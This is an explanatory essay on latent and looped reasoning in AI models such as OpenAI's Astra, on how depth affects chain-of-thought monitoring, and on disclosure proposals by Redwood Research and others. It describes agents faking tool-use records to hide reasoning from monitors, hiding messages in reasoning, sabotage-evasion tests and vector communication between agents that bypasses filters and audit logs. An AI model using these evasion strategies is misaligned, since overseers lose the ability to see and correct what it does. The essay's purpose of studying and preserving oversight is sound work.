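On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write a 2025 forecast in which AIs reason in unreadable vectors, examined OpenAI's defence. On this view, what matters is how many layers a result can pass through before the model has to write something, whether or not some of those layers are repeats.

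In Alexander's example, a four-layer model runs its middle two layers three times. The data pass through eight steps (layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4), as in an ordinary eight-layer model. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a 100-layer model would have to write down partial results along the way, and a monitor could read them. A 1,000-layer model wouldn't have to, and neither would a 100-layer model that loops ten times. People who accept this argument should object equally to the 1,000-layer model and the looped one.

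Alexander then asks why a company wouldn't loop its model a million times. One reason is that repeating a layer adds no new knowledge, much as giving a mathematician more time is different from finding a better one. Another is that, on a fixed budget, more loops per token mean fewer tokens of reasoning. Models also learn to reason in text partly from human writing, and developers can't yet train them to loop without limit instead. These are good reasons to expect few loops in Astra, but they depend on current costs and training methods, so they are weak evidence about later models.

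The comparison between looping and adding layers is mostly accurate. The essay on Astra's architecture also says that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one with the same maximum depth. Two exceptions are that a shared cache can extend the reasoning across tokens, and that looping gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers.

It is harder to say how much depth is safe. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity, who so far agree that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. Irving thinks that allowing hundreds of layers between tokens would be no real limit.

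The essay gives two rough estimates of the effect of adding layers. In a study its author worked on, models needed about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks they could do without writing out their reasoning, though the author isn't very confident in this figure. Joey Yudelson estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. If both estimates are right, doubling a model's depth would let it do tasks about six times as long without written reasoning, but would less than double its ability to evade monitors. Looping existing layers would probably help less than adding new ones in both cases.

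The Hugging Face attack made the essay's author more worried about small increases in depth. The agents faked records of their tool use. A model that can do this could move its reasoning into the faked records, where a monitor might not look. It would need only enough hidden reasoning to devise the trick, not to plan the whole attack. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust version of this strategy, and that ten or twenty times might be enough.

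*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, another forum essay, argues that a limit on depth can't be enforced when nobody has agreed on a number and companies don't publish their layer counts. It proposes a taboo on recurrence itself, and compares this to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even those less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. A taboo on recurrence is clearer than a limit on depth, but poorly suited to this purpose. Read literally, it would forbid Mamba and Kimi K3, which carry unreadable vectors from token to token but add only moderate depth, and allow an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers.

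### Whether latent thoughts could be easier to read

A more speculative argument is that latent reasoning could help oversight in the long run. Training a model to give better answers also changes its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Over time, the reasoning text may stop resembling ordinary English or reflecting what the model is computing. Latent thoughts look very different from answers, so training on answers might affect them less. A latent thought might also encode a whole sentence in one vector, which could be easier to interpret than many tokens that influence one another.

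The first part of the argument has some support. Pachocki expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. Google DeepMind has said its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible, according to Davies and Bearman.

The claim about compact thoughts is much weaker. A single vector can hold several ideas, which makes it harder to interpret. In the experiments on Coconut and CODI, some results that researchers could read had no influence on the answer. Sheffield and colleagues expect models with a lot of latent reasoning to be harder to interpret, because they may follow several lines of thought at once or rely on concepts that people don't have, but nobody has published a study of a large model of this kind.

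Researchers can apply the tools they use on latent thoughts to the internal vectors of a model that writes out its reasoning. Replacing the text with latent thoughts removes one source of evidence, so it helps monitoring only if the new vectors are much easier to read than the old ones. They were not much easier to read in the hint experiment by Ferreira and colleagues. Even if written reasoning eventually stops being informative, companies can keep using it until then, while interpretability improves.

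Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, share the worry about written reasoning but propose a different replacement. They would train a model so that dangerous skills, such as virology or hacking, sit in separate parts of the network. A monitor would record which parts the model uses for each token and raise an alarm if, for example, it used virology and deception together. The model wouldn't have to write anything for this to work. But Watts and Sokol haven't built such a model, and the skills might spread into parts that the monitor treats as harmless.

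### What industry and government bodies recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took a mild version of the first position in January 2026. Its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* advises that, until interpretability can provide similar insight, developers should, all else equal, prefer architectures that have to write out their reasoning to work through long chains of steps. A developer might, for instance, give up a small gain in capability if it would make the reasoning much less legible.

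The brief also says that other considerations may override this advice. That exception weakens the advice a great deal, because companies are tempted by latent reasoning precisely when the new design is cheaper or more capable. The Forum doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning either, since companies might then train it to look presentable. Giving outside experts confidential access would largely avoid that problem.

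*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant. In a summary of the report, Taylor recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs that let investigators reproduce a model's behaviour. For a latent reasoner, such logs would have to include the number and position of the unwritten steps.

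The report also recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because it can't plan sabotage without writing out its reasoning. If the next model can, the argument no longer holds, and this may go unnoticed unless someone has measured the change.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

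Secrecy is also risky because, as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out, a false belief that OpenAI is already racing towards unreadable reasoning could start such a race. On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published Astra's system card, Redwood Research proposed that companies disclose more. None of the three parts of its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* limits what a company may build.

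Companies would first report the rough range of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models, and outside evaluators would check the figures. "Near-frontier" covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. These reports could warn outsiders that a company was moving towards models that do long unwritten reasoning before it released one.

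This part would reveal few trade secrets. Evaluators could interview staff without seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false figures. The company could publish depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. A rival who learned that a new model was five times as deep would not know whether the cause was looping, latent thoughts or more layers. But interviews are a weaker check than reading the code, and depth doesn't measure how well a model can use it. Redwood therefore suggests also measuring whether a new method improves a model's unwritten reasoning by more than its overall ability would predict.

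The second part covers evidence of monitorability. Companies would publish their findings, and outside experts would review the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months. In one test, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and tries to complete the harmful one without a monitor noticing. Testers would begin with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor, in case it had been holding back. Such tests would reveal more about the danger than a depth figure. They would also expose more secrets, because outsiders would need to work with unreleased models. Testers could miss an ability to evade the monitor if they fine-tuned too little, or create one if they fine-tuned too much.

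Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what test results would make them acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood wants companies to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to such designs. This would reveal their intentions early, but it would also show competitors where they are investing. Each company would still write its own standards and could loosen them as long as it published the change.

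### How the proposal would treat three designs

| Design | What a depth report would show | What outsiders would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba hybrid | A moderate increase over a similar transformer | Does the company pass recurrent state between sessions or agents? |
| Looped model | An increase in proportion to the loops, if each has its own cache | How many loops can it use productively, and do they share a cache? |
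| Latent reasoner | An increase in proportion to the unwritten steps | Can anyone decode the steps, and do other models train on its output? |

Under the proposal, a Mamba hybrid probably wouldn't prompt a special review. That seems right, because its state can be rebuilt from its text, but it also means the proposal does nothing to make recurrent state easier to read.

For a looped model, the result depends on which loop count the company reports. Sheffield and colleagues think the greatest depth used in practice matters most, but say the greatest depth at which the model still works well could also be informative. The second figure would answer Greenblatt's question about the dial.

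The latent reasoners that researchers have described so far, such as the 1-billion-parameter full-bandwidth transformer, are far too weak to count as near-frontier. A large one would stand out immediately, but outsiders would hear about the design only after a company had scaled it up.

A company could also use a latent reasoner to train an ordinary model. The ordinary model would have low depth, but it might learn skills, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, that it couldn't have developed while people monitored its output. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

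### Messages and memories stored as vectors

Depth is a poor measure of what happens when several agents share unreadable state. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists communication between agents as a separate target for oversight, alongside written reasoning, actions and internal activations. Agents currently communicate mostly in text, so a monitor can read their messages.

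Efficiency gives developers a reason to have agents exchange internal vectors instead of readable text. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* describes LatentMAS, a method that does this and makes agents faster and more accurate while using fewer tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an operator who did this just to save time or money would also stop content filters and audit logs from covering the messages.

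If one agent reads a long document and hands its KV cache to a second agent, the second can act on the document even though the text never appears in its transcript. The handover may barely change depth, because the first agent computed the cache in ordinary forward passes. Redwood acknowledges that a depth measure can miss this, and asks companies to say whether their agents communicate in vectors, share parts of their caches or store shared memories as vectors. An investigator with both transcripts and a record of the handover could still rebuild the cache, but without that record the second agent's behaviour could look inexplicable.

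Depth also leaves out work that agents do in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track total computation too. They think that building deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research, but that connecting the models through vectors may be easy once a company has them.

Memories stored as vectors add to depth under their definition. They consider this less worrying than Coconut because the loop is slower, and they discuss an alternative definition that would exempt loops that run only once a day or week. Such an exemption would suit a measure of fast reasoning, but it would leave out an agent that spends months developing a plan in notes nobody can read.

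### What developers have disclosed so far

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details, and for measures of how legible and faithful the reasoning is, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much seeing the reasoning improves monitoring compared with seeing actions alone. At least one company had reported on each item, but none had covered them all. Most of the results come from the companies' private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce them or compare the companies.

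None of the three appears to have adopted Redwood's full proposal by early December 2026. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 is the closest thing to a depth report on a leading closed model. It gives a ratio, as Redwood suggests, but GPT-4's architecture is secret and no outside evaluator has publicly confirmed the figure. Google DeepMind researchers have published depth bounds for the open Gemma 3 models, but not for Gemini.

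European rules offer another route. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations and safeguards and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office could learn a lot from these samples when a model writes out its reasoning, but much less when it reasons in vectors.

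Disclosure may not be enough to change what companies do. OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, drew heavy criticism for it, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability.
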